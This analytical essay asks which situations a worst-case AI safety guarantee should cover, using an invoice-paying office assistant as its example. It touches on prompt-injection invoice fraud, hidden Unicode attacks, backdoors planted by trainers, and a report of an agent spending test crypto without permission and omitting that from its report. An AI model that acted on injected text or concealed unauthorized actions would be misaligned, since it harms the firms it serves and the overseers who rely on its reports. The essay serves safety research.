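# Which situations a worst-case AI safety guarantee should cover

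## What a worst-case safety guarantee claims

A worst-case safety guarantee is a claim that an AI system will never do some forbidden thing in any situation within a stated range. Researchers already check such claims for some narrow systems. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, cites ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Software can prove that the outputs of such a network stay within set limits for every input in a given region, rather than testing only a sample of inputs.

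Most safety claims about AI are weaker than a worst-case guarantee. They report how often the system failed on a set of test cases. A low failure rate is good enough for many uses, but not when a single failure does more harm than anybody will accept.

In AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what people intend, this discussion goes back to Paul Christiano. In May 2016 Christiano wrote about catastrophes, events so bad that even one would be unacceptable, and sketched a model of learning in which an agent might avoid them. In February 2018 Christiano argued that a powerful system that fails may quickly do irreversible damage, so good average performance on the training data is not enough. The system must never fail too badly, even when conditions change or the failure is improbable. Christiano thought this difficulty was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems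 built with ordinary machine learning might prove impossible, but still saw plausible ways to attack it.

### An assistant that can pay invoices

One example is an office assistant, built on a language model, that reads a firm's email, looks things up in the accounts and can pay invoices from the firm's bank account. The forbidden outcome is that it pays an invoice nobody authorised.

Assistants like this are close to what people already use. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, large American banks were detecting personal AI agents inside customers' accounts in October 2026, often because customers had handed over their passwords. Microsoft (2026) described a fraud campaign of more than a million emails whose sender posed as the target companies' chief executives and asked their accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000, attaching a fake invoice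 and a forged email thread. Those emails were aimed at human readers, but in October 2026 Sublime Security, an email-security company, reported an invoice fraud campaign that added prompt injection aimed at AI agents. Prompt injection is text that arrives as ordinary content but that a model may treat as an instruction.

Stating a guarantee for the assistant requires three terms. A *situation* is everything the assistant has observed up to the moment it acts, together with the state of the world it acts on, including facts it cannot see, such as whether a thief controls the finance director's email account. The *input* is only what the assistant observes, so two situations can give the same input even if an approval is genuine in one and forged in the other. A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that the assistant uses to turn inputs into actions.

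### Rare failures and no failures

Write π for the policy, F for the forbidden outcome and s for a situation. An average-case claim needs a distribution D, which gives the probability of each situation, and a tolerated failure rate ε:

> Pr[ π produces F in s, when s is drawn from D ] ≤ ε

A worst-case claim has no probabilities in it. It needs a set of situations S, the range:

> for every s in S, π does not produce F in s

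*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) is a current example of the first kind. It proposes giving each agent a safety score, "the probability that an agent operates safely under a given condition". It also notes that agents in production almost always sample their outputs at random instead of picking the likeliest one. Sampling complicates the second kind of claim too, because the guarantee must either hold for every output the policy can sample or allow a stated probability of failure within each situation.

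Suppose the assistant meets an average-case claim with ε at one in a million emails. If a provider's assistants read ten million emails a day, the claim permits ten wrong payments a day on average. The claim also covers only emails drawn from D. A fraudster who finds one email that reliably causes a wrong payment can send it to every firm that uses the assistant, and the failure rate on those emails is 1.

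Testing has the same limit. If 10,000 trials on random draws from D produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate on D is below about 3 in 10,000. We can't conclude anything from those trials about how the system handles an email that D produces once in a billion draws.

Worst-case claims still rest on assumptions. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems, but notes that they can miss rare events and depend on assumed input distributions that may not hold in practice. It describes worst-case guarantees as hard to obtain because the proof tools scale badly and because someone has to make assumptions about the environment. Both kinds of guarantee therefore depend on a description of the world, which must cover how likely situations are for a probabilistic guarantee and which situations count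 as possible for a worst-case one.

Some claims combine worst-case and average-case guarantees, and readers can easily mistake them for stronger claims. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) compares two error measures for a classifier. The ordinary error is the probability that the classifier mislabels an example X drawn from a distribution D. The robust error is the probability that it mislabels *some* input within a set distance of X. This second measure is worst-case around each example but average-case over the examples. Under the paper's definition, a classifier is robust if it labels every nearby input correctly for more than 99% of draws, so nearly 1% of draws can still have a mislabeled input nearby.

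### Three candidates for the range

The worst-case formula works for any S, so whoever writes the guarantee has to choose one. There are three main candidates.

An *all-input guarantee* covers every input the system could be given, likely or not. A guarantee over *reachable situations* covers those that can arise in deployment, given the starting conditions, the environment and the system's own actions. A guarantee over *constructible inputs* covers those that an adversary with stated knowledge, access, time and computing power could produce; security engineers call such a statement about an attacker a threat model. (Where the range is a set of inputs, S contains the situations in which the system receives one of them.)

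For the office assistant, the three come out as follows:

- **All inputs.** Whatever the assistant receives, including text that nobody will ever write, it does not pay an invoice nobody authorised.
- **Reachable situations.** In every situation that can arise at this firm, with its staff, suppliers, software and the assistant's own earlier actions, it does not pay an invoice nobody authorised.
- **Constructible inputs.** No outsider who can email the firm but cannot see inside the model, and who has one month and a stated computing budget, can produce an email that makes it pay an invoice nobody authorised.

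An assistant that keeps the first promise also keeps the other two, but the first is hard to keep, and developers do not always attempt it. *BarrierSteer* (2026) presents a method for steering a language model's internal states towards a region that a classifier has learned to treat as safe. The paper states that the method gives no worst-case guarantee, because that would require the learned region to match the actual safety of the text for all possible prompts and generations. The safety data are finite, and the space of generations is enormous. An internal state can also look safe to the classifier and still lead to unsafe text a few layers later.

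In principle, a system can fail on some inputs even though no realistic attacker could find any of them. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) demonstrates this for a classification task. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find small changes to an input that fool the classifier, but an attacker limited to polynomial time, the usual theoretical stand-in for feasible computation, cannot find them without breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. That classifier would fail a guarantee covering all inputs but could pass one limited to constructible inputs. The paper compares this with encryption, where many useful schemes are secure only against attackers with bounded computing power.

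Reachable situations and constructible inputs overlap, and neither set contains the other.

An attacker can produce some inputs that would never arise by chance. Sublime Security has also reported attacks hidden in invisible Unicode characters, which a person reading the email does not see and no supplier would type by accident. If the firm's mail system strips those characters before the assistant reads the email, the input is still constructible, but the situation in which the assistant acts on it is unreachable. The same is true of an attack that requires a copy of the model's weights, if the threat model includes an attacker with a copy but nobody hostile actually has one.

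Systems also spend money wrongly when no attacker is involved. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes an investor whose shopping agent bought 72 eggs when there were no eggs on the shopping list. When asked why, the agent could find no reason. An OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and then left the spending out of its report, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*. The invoice assistant could go wrong in a similar way. For example, the bank connection might drop halfway through a payment, a bookkeeper might merge two suppliers with similar names, and a note the assistant wrote to itself last week might then appear to approve the wrong bill. An outsider who can only send email cannot see the ledger or arrange this combination of events, but it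 may well occur by chance across thousands of firms over several years.

What one needs to know about failures also depends on whether the danger comes from an attacker or from chance. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, distinguishes the two, mostly with examples from AI training. Something optimising against you will search for bad cases, so you need to know whether there is one it could find. If a random process selects the situations, you need to know how common the bad cases are. On that view, a worst-case claim over reachable situations can be stricter than necessary when the only danger is chance. It is still useful when nobody can estimate the frequencies, or when even one wrong payment is unacceptable.

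### Whether a safe policy exists, whether training finds it, whether anyone can tell

Once the range is fixed, people tend to ask whether the guarantee is "possible". That word runs together three questions with separate answers.

A guarantee is *satisfiable* if at least one useful policy would meet it. The word "useful" is needed because an assistant that never pays anything keeps all three promises above. A guarantee is *trainable* if a feasible training process finds such a policy. It is *checkable* if someone can establish, with an acceptable amount of resources, that a given system meets it.

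A model that satisfies a worst-case guarantee may exist even if it is impractical to find by training. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a two-class classification task for which a robust classifier exists and relatively few examples contain enough information to find it. An easily learned linear rule does well on ordinary inputs. But within the broad class of algorithms that learn only from statistical averages over the data, never from individual examples, no efficient algorithm can learn a classifier that withstands even small changes to the input.

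Degwekar and colleagues describe a related construction that makes the reason easier to see. Each example is a string of bits. In class 0, the string begins with a 0, followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output nobody can feasibly tell from true randomness without a secret key. In class 1, it begins with a 1, followed by truly random bits. A learner can classify every ordinary example correctly by reading the first bit. If an adversary sets the first bit to 0 every time, the learner has to tell the generator's output from true randomness, which is infeasible without the key. Someone who holds the key can write down a classifier that withstands this change, so one exists, but training will not find it.

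This may be rare outside constructed examples. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task that has an efficient robust classifier but is hard to learn, in their strong sense of hard, would also yield basic cryptographic tools. They say they would be very surprised to get such tools from natural tasks such as sorting images. Their optimistic reading is that the right training algorithm for natural tasks exists but nobody has discovered it yet. Either way, repeated failures to train a safe invoice assistant would be poor evidence that no safe one is possible.

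Even if a system can be trained to meet a worst-case guarantee, it may not be possible to check that it does. A single unauthorised payment would refute the guarantee, but establishing it requires an argument that covers all of S, which a long search that finds no failures does not provide. A commenter on Christiano's 2018 post made this point about training against an adversary that searches for failures. With enough help, the adversary might find them all, but the commenter thought it would be very hard to *know* that it had.

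Sometimes the obstacle to knowing is mathematical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input. Every such network, whether or not its trainer was honest, maps some pairs of different inputs to almost the same output. An invoice checker built this way could give a forged invoice almost the same output as a genuine one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find such pairs. But a dishonest trainer can generate the first layer together with a secret vector, then add that vector to any input to get a different input with almost the same output.

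The guarantee "no such pair exists" is false of every network in the class. "Nobody can produce such a pair" is true of the honestly trained network but false of the other, because its trainer holds the secret. A buyer with every weight and unlimited computing power still could not reliably tell which network they had, because the two are so close statistically that any test has at most a small advantage over guessing. That advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses more. The proof covers only this restricted class of networks, which does not include the language models inside email assistants.

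## Requiring safe behaviour on every possible input

Anyone can specify which inputs an all-input guarantee covers without knowing where the system will be used. For the invoice assistant, it covers every sequence of text that fits in the model's context window, the stretch of text a model can read at one time. Nobody has to predict which suppliers the firm will have next year, how its staff will word their emails or what a fraudster will try.

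Forecasts like these are difficult to make and go out of date. Software can sometimes verify a system over a limited region of inputs, but Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers the verification easier than ensuring that the region covers what the system will meet in deployment. If the firm buys a Portuguese subsidiary, changes banks or lets the assistant read its chat messages, someone has to revisit any guarantee that relied on last year's forecast. A guarantee that covers every input still holds after all three changes, provided that the model stays the same and the new material still reaches it as text.

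A guarantee over every possible input also holds however capable attackers become, because there is no failing input for them to find. A guarantee over only the inputs attackers can construct can fail when they get more computing power, steal a copy of the weights or invent a new technique. The all-input guarantee also rules out planted failures. If a dishonest trainer hides a trigger in the model, meaning a feature of the input that makes it switch to harmful behaviour, the model violates the guarantee even if nobody else could ever discover the trigger.

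Agents that take many steps provide a less obvious reason. Suppose that, whatever text is in the context window, the assistant's next action is never a forbidden one. Then this holds at the first step and at the ten-thousandth, whatever notes the assistant wrote in between, because the model sees those notes only as text in its context window. Nobody has to work out which histories are possible. (The argument needs a forbidden outcome that someone can recognise from the input and the action alone, and some demands of this kind are ones that no useful policy can meet.)

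Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that society will tolerate a lower probability of catastrophe from more capable systems because they can do more damage, and that the tolerated probability falls towards zero as capability grows. Yao therefore counts an agent as safe only if someone has proved that it causes no catastrophe on any possible input. This conclusion doesn't follow, because even a tolerated probability of one in a trillion is a rate over some distribution of inputs, and it implies nothing about inputs that the distribution never produces. The better reason to cover every possible input is that nobody knows the distribution.

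### How many inputs there are

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an input of exactly 1,000 tokens, the number of different inputs is

> 50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

because the base-10 logarithm of 50,000 is about 4.699. A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10^36 of them. And 1,000 tokens is only a page or two of text. At 100,000 tokens, the exponent rises to about 470,000.

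Testing can't make a dent in a range like this. A billion tests of the 1,000-token assistant would cover about one input in 10^4,690.

A guarantee can be possible even when the number of inputs is huge. An assistant with no connection to the bank cannot pay an invoice on any of its 10^4,699 inputs, and checking how the firm has set it up is enough to establish that. Whether a guarantee is possible depends on whether the system has some structure that lets a short argument cover many inputs at once.

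### Proofs about ordinary software

Ordinary software often has that structure. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, programs that run a library on large amounts of generated data to detect crashes. Anthropic expressed the expected outcome of each test as a formal property of the compiled program, and Claude wrote a proof of it. The kernel of Rocq, a program that checks proofs mechanically, determined whether each proof was valid.

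*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports proofs that, at 239 places where a test hands data to a library, the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, far more than for the 1,000-token assistant.

Proofs cover this many cases together rather than one by one. For a routine that copies incoming bytes into an N-byte buffer, the prover looks for a statement that stays true throughout, such as "the routine has copied at most N bytes so far". The prover then shows that the statement is true before the first byte arrives, and that if it is true before a pass through the loop, it is still true afterwards. These two steps cover inputs of every length and content. Programmers tend to write code with regularities like this because they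 have to understand it themselves.

The proofs are still enormous. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, gives a total of about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. During the project, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs missed by fuzzing, which had tested only a sample of the inputs that the proofs had to cover.

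"Every input" has a precise and fairly narrow meaning here. EconoTimes explains that the proofs treat each program as a single-threaded binary for RISC-V, a type of processor, running with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux. The proofs cover every input within the size limit, but they hold only when the real machine behaves like the modelled one, and they do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs. A guarantee for all inputs removes the need to predict which inputs will occur, but it still depends on assumptions about everything else.

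Other projects make the same trade-off. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines contain the specifications and a description of how the processor executes instructions. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86, a processor family that is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that a checked proof holds only for its own model and specification. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to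 choosing what to prove and what to assume.

The libraries had a big advantage over the invoice assistant on that last point, because engineers know how to express "the program exits without a memory error" mathematically. Nobody has a comparable definition of an unauthorised payment that applies to every possible email thread.

### What network verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Neural networks are harder to prove things about than ordinary programs, because training produces millions of numbers with no loops or comments to suggest a useful statement to prove. Researchers have run an annual competition for network verifiers since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part on 25 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank 13 tools in *The 7th International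 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* and still call network verification an open problem.

Each task in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers' typical example is a network that recognises handwritten digits, together with one image and a number ε. The tool must either prove that no change of up to ε to each pixel alters the network's answer, or find a change that does. The time limits within a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, so a benchmark of 100 tasks allows an average of at most 3.6 minutes per task. Each tool runs on a single rented machine, which may have a graphics card with up to 24 GB of memory. A correct result earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time scores zero.

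These guarantees cover every input in a region, but the region is usually tiny. The standard images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels. If each pixel can vary by 0.03 either way on a scale from 0 to 1, the region around an image fills at most about one part in 10^958 of the space of possible images. Each image needs its own proof.

Networks with few inputs are easier to verify. The competition's benchmarks also include the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which take only five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Tools can cover large regions of a five-dimensional space, and solvers can settle many questions about such networks without approximation. Other benchmarks use much larger image classifiers and vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but these are still far smaller than the model inside an invoice assistant.

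Even an exact proof may not quite describe the network as it runs, because many verifiers assume unlimited numerical precision, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the limits exactly. They did not penalise a tool for a counterexample whose output missed the target by less than 0.0001, but they no longer used it to mark another tool's proof wrong. They note that an input very close to a boundary can still fall on either side of it, depending on the software that runs the network.

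### Why a wider range costs more

Many of the networks in these competitions consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. Once a verifier has fixed which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose lowest value over a region is easy to find. Verification is hard because n units can have up to 2^n on-off patterns.

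Verifiers avoid most of the patterns by computing bounds. If the inputs can vary only slightly, the verifier can often show that a unit stays on or stays off throughout the region, so it needs to consider only one case for that unit. For the remaining units, it has to tighten the bounds or split the problem in two. Widening the region leaves more units undecided, and each new split can double the work. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines these bounds with splitting and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics card.

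The number of input dimensions also affects how hard it is to check every input. In a network with two inputs and one layer of 32 ReLU units, each unit switches on or off along a straight line. The 32 lines can cut the plane into at most 529 pieces, which a laptop can check in an instant. With 32 inputs, the same 32 units can produce 2^32 pieces, or about 4.3 billion.

Cruder methods have the same problem in a different form. Suppose two units each copy an input x between 0 and 1, and the network outputs their difference, which is always zero. A tool that tracks only each unit's range of values can show only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. If the tool splits the range of x into ten equal parts and checks each separately, the bound narrows to between −0.1 and 0.1. For a network with 784 inputs, splitting each input's range into ten parts gives 10^784 regions to check.

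Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete (recounted in Großmann, 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*). If P ≠ NP, as is usually assumed, no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. For one class of simplified transformers, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed in 2026 that verification is EXPSPACE-complete, a much harder category in which even the memory required can grow exponentially.

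A single failing input refutes a guarantee, but there is no known way to prove one for networks in general with a similarly short piece of evidence. Yao argues that certifying an AI policy is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for proving that no failing input exists, even with some tolerance for error. Yao concludes that the check could take longer than the age of the universe for a powerful AI.

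These theorems describe the hardest networks in a class, and a developer does not have to build one of those. Großmann, who argues that alignment is unsolvable in general, also notes that the theorems do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. A developer can train a network to satisfy the property by a wide margin, and loose bounds may then be enough to verify it. The NP-completeness result already applies to bounded regions, so shrinking the range of inputs reduces the computation many real checks need but leaves the problem in the same complexity class.

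### Agarwal's two theorems

Agarwal combines results like these into a general case against certifying AI systems over all inputs. A verification procedure takes a system and returns "aligned" or "unaligned". It is *sound* if it never passes a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters in the system. Agarwal concludes that no procedure can have all three properties when alignment depends on behaviour over the full range of inputs, although a procedure can have any two.

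A very small classifier serves as the running example. Its input x is a number between 0 and 1, it has one parameter θ, and it outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise:

> f_θ(x) = 1 if x > θ, and 0 if x ≤ θ

The right output is always 1, and a system counts as aligned if it gives that output on at least 95% of the interval, which means θ ≤ 0.05. So the system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not. They give different answers only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, and a tester who never tries an input in that gap will not see any difference. (With its 5% allowance this is really an average-case property in the sense of the previous section, but the argument does not depend on that. A requirement of 100% would only move the boundary to θ = 0.)

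The first theorem is that no sound and complete procedure can be tractable. The proof relies on the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks, and on Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, for systems that can carry out any computation. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

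No procedure can correctly sort all possible assistants into safe and unsafe. For any program Q, we can build an invoice assistant that runs Q and then, if Q ever finishes, pays a fraudulent invoice. This assistant is safe exactly when Q runs forever. A procedure that correctly sorted all assistants would therefore determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

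The second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete. A tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system behave identically on all of them. The procedure must therefore give both systems the same verdict. A sound procedure cannot pass the misaligned system, so it must also reject the aligned one, which makes it incomplete.

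For the threshold classifier, the proof also gives a number. Any n test inputs divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and at least one gap must be 1/(n + 1) wide or wider. Put the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in the middle of that gap. The tester can't tell the systems on one side of the boundary from those on the other, so a sound procedure has to reject them all. It then wrongly rejects aligned systems over a stretch of θ at least this wide:

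> 1 / (2(n + 1))

Nine test inputs, for instance, leave a stretch of at least 1/20.

### Reading the parameters

The second theorem is much weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the verifier can only query the system. But Agarwal defines a verification procedure as something that receives the system itself, including its parameters. In the running example, a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This takes one step, is always correct and requires no test inputs.

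Even a verifier that only asks questions can do better than the lower bound suggests. It knows that the boundary is at 0.05, so it can test just x = 0.05. If the output is 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. The proof of the lower bound rules out this strategy by making the verifier choose its questions before the boundary is set.

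The proof also assumes that the verifier fixes all its questions in advance. A verifier that chooses each question based on the last answer can start at 0.5, then try 0.25 or 0.75, and keep halving the interval. After nine questions it has narrowed θ down to within 1/512. Wherever the boundary falls, it then wrongly rejects a stretch at most that wide, which is well below the supposed minimum of 1/20.

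The paper's own experiment shows what a verifier can prove by reading a network's parameters. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A verifier then tracked intervals through the network, much as in the example with the two copies of x. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square. For boxes covering 64% or more, it could not reach a conclusion, and for the full square it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002.

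The verifier covered all of the infinitely many inputs in the certified part of the square without testing any, so this does not confirm the theorem it is meant to support. The failure on the larger boxes does not show a fundamental limit either. Thirty-two lines divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, so an exact check of this network is quick. The network also classified only 95% of a grid of test points correctly. If some of its errors lie inside the square, the property is false there and no sound verifier should certify it.

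Agarwal also claims that the second theorem would hold even if P equalled NP. That is wrong for a verifier that can read the weights. A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems could decide exactly whether a ReLU network satisfies a linear property at every point of a region, so the number of test inputs would not matter.

What remains of the theorem is still important for anyone who buys AI over the internet. A firm that can only send emails to its assistant and watch the results cannot establish an all-input guarantee by doing so, however long it tries, unless it already knows a lot about how the assistant works. It needs the weights, or a proof from somebody who has them. (As the compressed networks with planted secrets showed, even the weights are sometimes not enough.)

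### One procedure for all systems, or a proof for one

The first theorem, Rice's theorem, holds up better. It rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but most people writing a guarantee need only a proof about a particular program, which the theorem does not rule out. The theorem applies to programs in ordinary languages as well as to AI systems, and Claude still proved that test programs for 123 libraries never crash. EconoTimes reports that Claude found no proof for some other targets. A complete method would have settled those too, but the lack of one does not weaken the proofs Claude did find.

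A worst-case guarantee needs soundness more than completeness or speed. If the verifier sometimes rejects a safe assistant, the developer can change the design and try again. Agarwal describes a trade-off among the three properties, in which exact solvers give up speed, bound methods give up completeness, and red-teaming and benchmarks give up soundness. Giving up soundness may be acceptable for an average-case claim, but it defeats the purpose of a worst-case guarantee.

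Agarwal concedes in a remark that undecidability also fails to apply to today's language models for a simpler reason. Rice's theorem applies only to systems that can perform unlimited computation. A model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision has finitely many possible inputs and does a limited amount of computation on each token. In principle, an algorithm could determine whether the model behaves safely on every input by running it on each one and checking the results. With 10^4,699 inputs, that algorithm is useless in practice, but the obstacle is the amount of computation, which better methods can reduce.

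An agent that saves notes to files and reads them back is harder to classify, since its files can keep growing. Its eventual behaviour may again be undecidable. A guarantee about the model's next action for every possible content of the context window avoids this problem, because the window has only finitely many possible contents at each step.

### Systems that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose that developers instead build systems only from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. Alignment then comes from the architecture, so nobody has to check for it afterwards. Melo and colleagues also want every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

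Requiring an assistant to halt on every input does not make its safety easier to decide. Consider an assistant that receives a number n, runs some program Q for n steps and pays a fraudulent invoice if Q has finished by then. This assistant always halts, but it is safe for every n exactly when Q never finishes, so deciding whether such assistants are safe is as hard as before. A limit on the number of steps does help if it is the same for all inputs. An assistant that always stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols, which leaves finitely many cases to check. A fixed context window has much the same effect.

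*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) explicitly disputes this solution. Part of its argument uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel's theorem implies that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Some safe systems may therefore have no safety proof in the chosen framework, which is again a loss of completeness. But a firm that wants one provably safe assistant is no worse off because other safe assistants have no proof.

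The reply to Melo and colleagues' proposal relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof describes the run of a computer program as a grid, with time along one side and memory along the other. Each program has a corresponding statement that some finite grid satisfies exactly when the program eventually finishes, because only a run that finishes fits in a finite grid. So considering only finite machines does not restore decidability if the guarantee has to cover machines of every finite size.

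But the firm's assistant runs on hardware of a known size. Gumbau Mezquita grants that safety is decidable for a single fixed finite structure, though the check may be intractable. This doesn't conflict with Melo and colleagues. They disagree about systems that change themselves. According to Gumbau Mezquita, a general AI will rewrite its own code, and no algorithm can tell from the safety of the present version whether the next one will be safe. A second AI that supervises the first doesn't help, because it would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor.

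This again concerns an algorithm that must handle every possible way a system could change itself, but a designer can choose one way. For example, the designer could let the system replace itself only after a small fixed program has checked a proof that the new version meets the same guarantee and keeps the same replacement rule. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even if the proof was hard to find. If the first version is safe and the checker and the rules of proof are sound, then every later version is safe too, even if it behaves quite differently from the one before.

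The drawback is that the system must reject safe improvements that it cannot prove safe, and it may eventually find no acceptable improvement at all. Gumbau Mezquita regards proof-carrying code, which works in a similar way, as a sacrifice of generality. That is fair, but it makes the dispute partly about what should count as general. The theorems do not show that a system under such a rule must be too limited to be useful.

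For the invoice assistant, the most practical form of Melo and colleagues' idea would leave the language model unproved and put a small program between it and the bank. The program would release a payment only if the amount and account matched an approval with a valid digital signature. A proof about this program would cover every request the model could send, including those caused by an attacker. Claude and the AlphaProof Code agents have already proved properties of ordinary software of this kind. The guarantee would be that no payment leaves without a matching signed approval, whatever the model reads or writes. It would not protect against a thief who has stolen the finance director's signing key.

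## Whether any useful system could meet the demand

If a thief has the signing key, the firm can have a proof that covers every input and still lose its money. A guarantee could instead forbid the loss itself, but a useful assistant might not be able to keep it. Several published arguments suggest that no useful system can meet the strongest worst-case guarantees. If these arguments are right, better proof methods won't help, because there is no safe and useful system to verify.

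### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

In his 2016 model of learning with catastrophes, Christiano assumes that some policy can meet the demand. An agent interacts with its surroundings in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript, the full record of what the agent observed and did. During training, the developer has an oracle that can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. The oracle could be a quality-control analyst for a weak system, but it would have to be people working with AI tools for a system whose harmful actions might look innocent to a person. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has done anything in the world. Once the agent is at work, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure.

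The assumption is that at least one policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, no matter what happens outside the agent. With unlimited computing power, training is then simple. The developer searches every possible environment for one in which the agent's transcript is catastrophic, adds that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats until the search finds nothing. A competent learner needs only finitely many rounds. The search takes exponential time, which makes a safe policy hard to find but doesn't affect whether one exists.

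Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, pointed out that no policy can meet the demand if the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only outcomes. For any observation that the oracle would call catastrophic, such as a bank statement showing that $50,000 has gone to a fraudster, some environment produces it whatever the agent does, perhaps because the bank's own software is broken. Every policy fails in that environment, even that of an assistant that switches itself off on the first morning.

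Shah's first remedy is to limit what the environment can do. The firm might assume that the bank moves money only when the assistant tells it to, so the assistant can always prevent a fraudulent payment by not requesting it. This assumption reduces the range of situations the guarantee covers, and somebody has to defend it. It is false if a bookkeeper can also log in and pay bills.

The alternative is to judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome, which Christiano's 2016 model mostly did already. In that model, the oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that we have a right to expect the agent to handle them. So even this model did not demand safety on every input. Broken bank software no longer counts against the assistant, because the assistant made no bad decision. If the oracle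 judges each decision separately, a safe policy exists as long as every possible history leaves the agent at least one acceptable action.

That saves the assumption, but it changes what the firm gets. Shah noted that the oracle might in effect be checking whether the agent's actions were *knowably* going to cause something bad. Shah thought this sounded very much like asking for corrigibility, roughly a disposition to accept human oversight and correction. Corrigibility is a more modest aim than preventing every catastrophe. A thief whose forgery would fool any careful clerk can take the firm's money without the assistant breaking its guarantee.

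"Knowably" also needs a standard of diligence. If the oracle considers only what the assistant happened to read, the assistant can avoid blame by never opening the accounts. If the oracle considers everything that anyone could find out, the assistant will keep investigating suppliers and never pay them. A workable rule would list the checks the assistant must make before it pays, such as comparing the account number with the supplier's record and looking for a signed approval. A payment would then be a bad decision if the assistant skipped a check or ignored the result.

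Shah would also accept some failures. In a *benign* failure, a system behaves oddly in a new situation, but not in a way that systematically works against human values. In a *malign* failure, it applies its intelligence to the wrong goal. Shah thinks that nobody can eliminate every benign failure and that this is probably fine. Benign failures may well be acceptable when the main fear is a powerful system with its own aims, but they aren't for the invoice assistant, because a payment made by mistake costs the firm as much as a deliberate one.

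### Two situations that look the same

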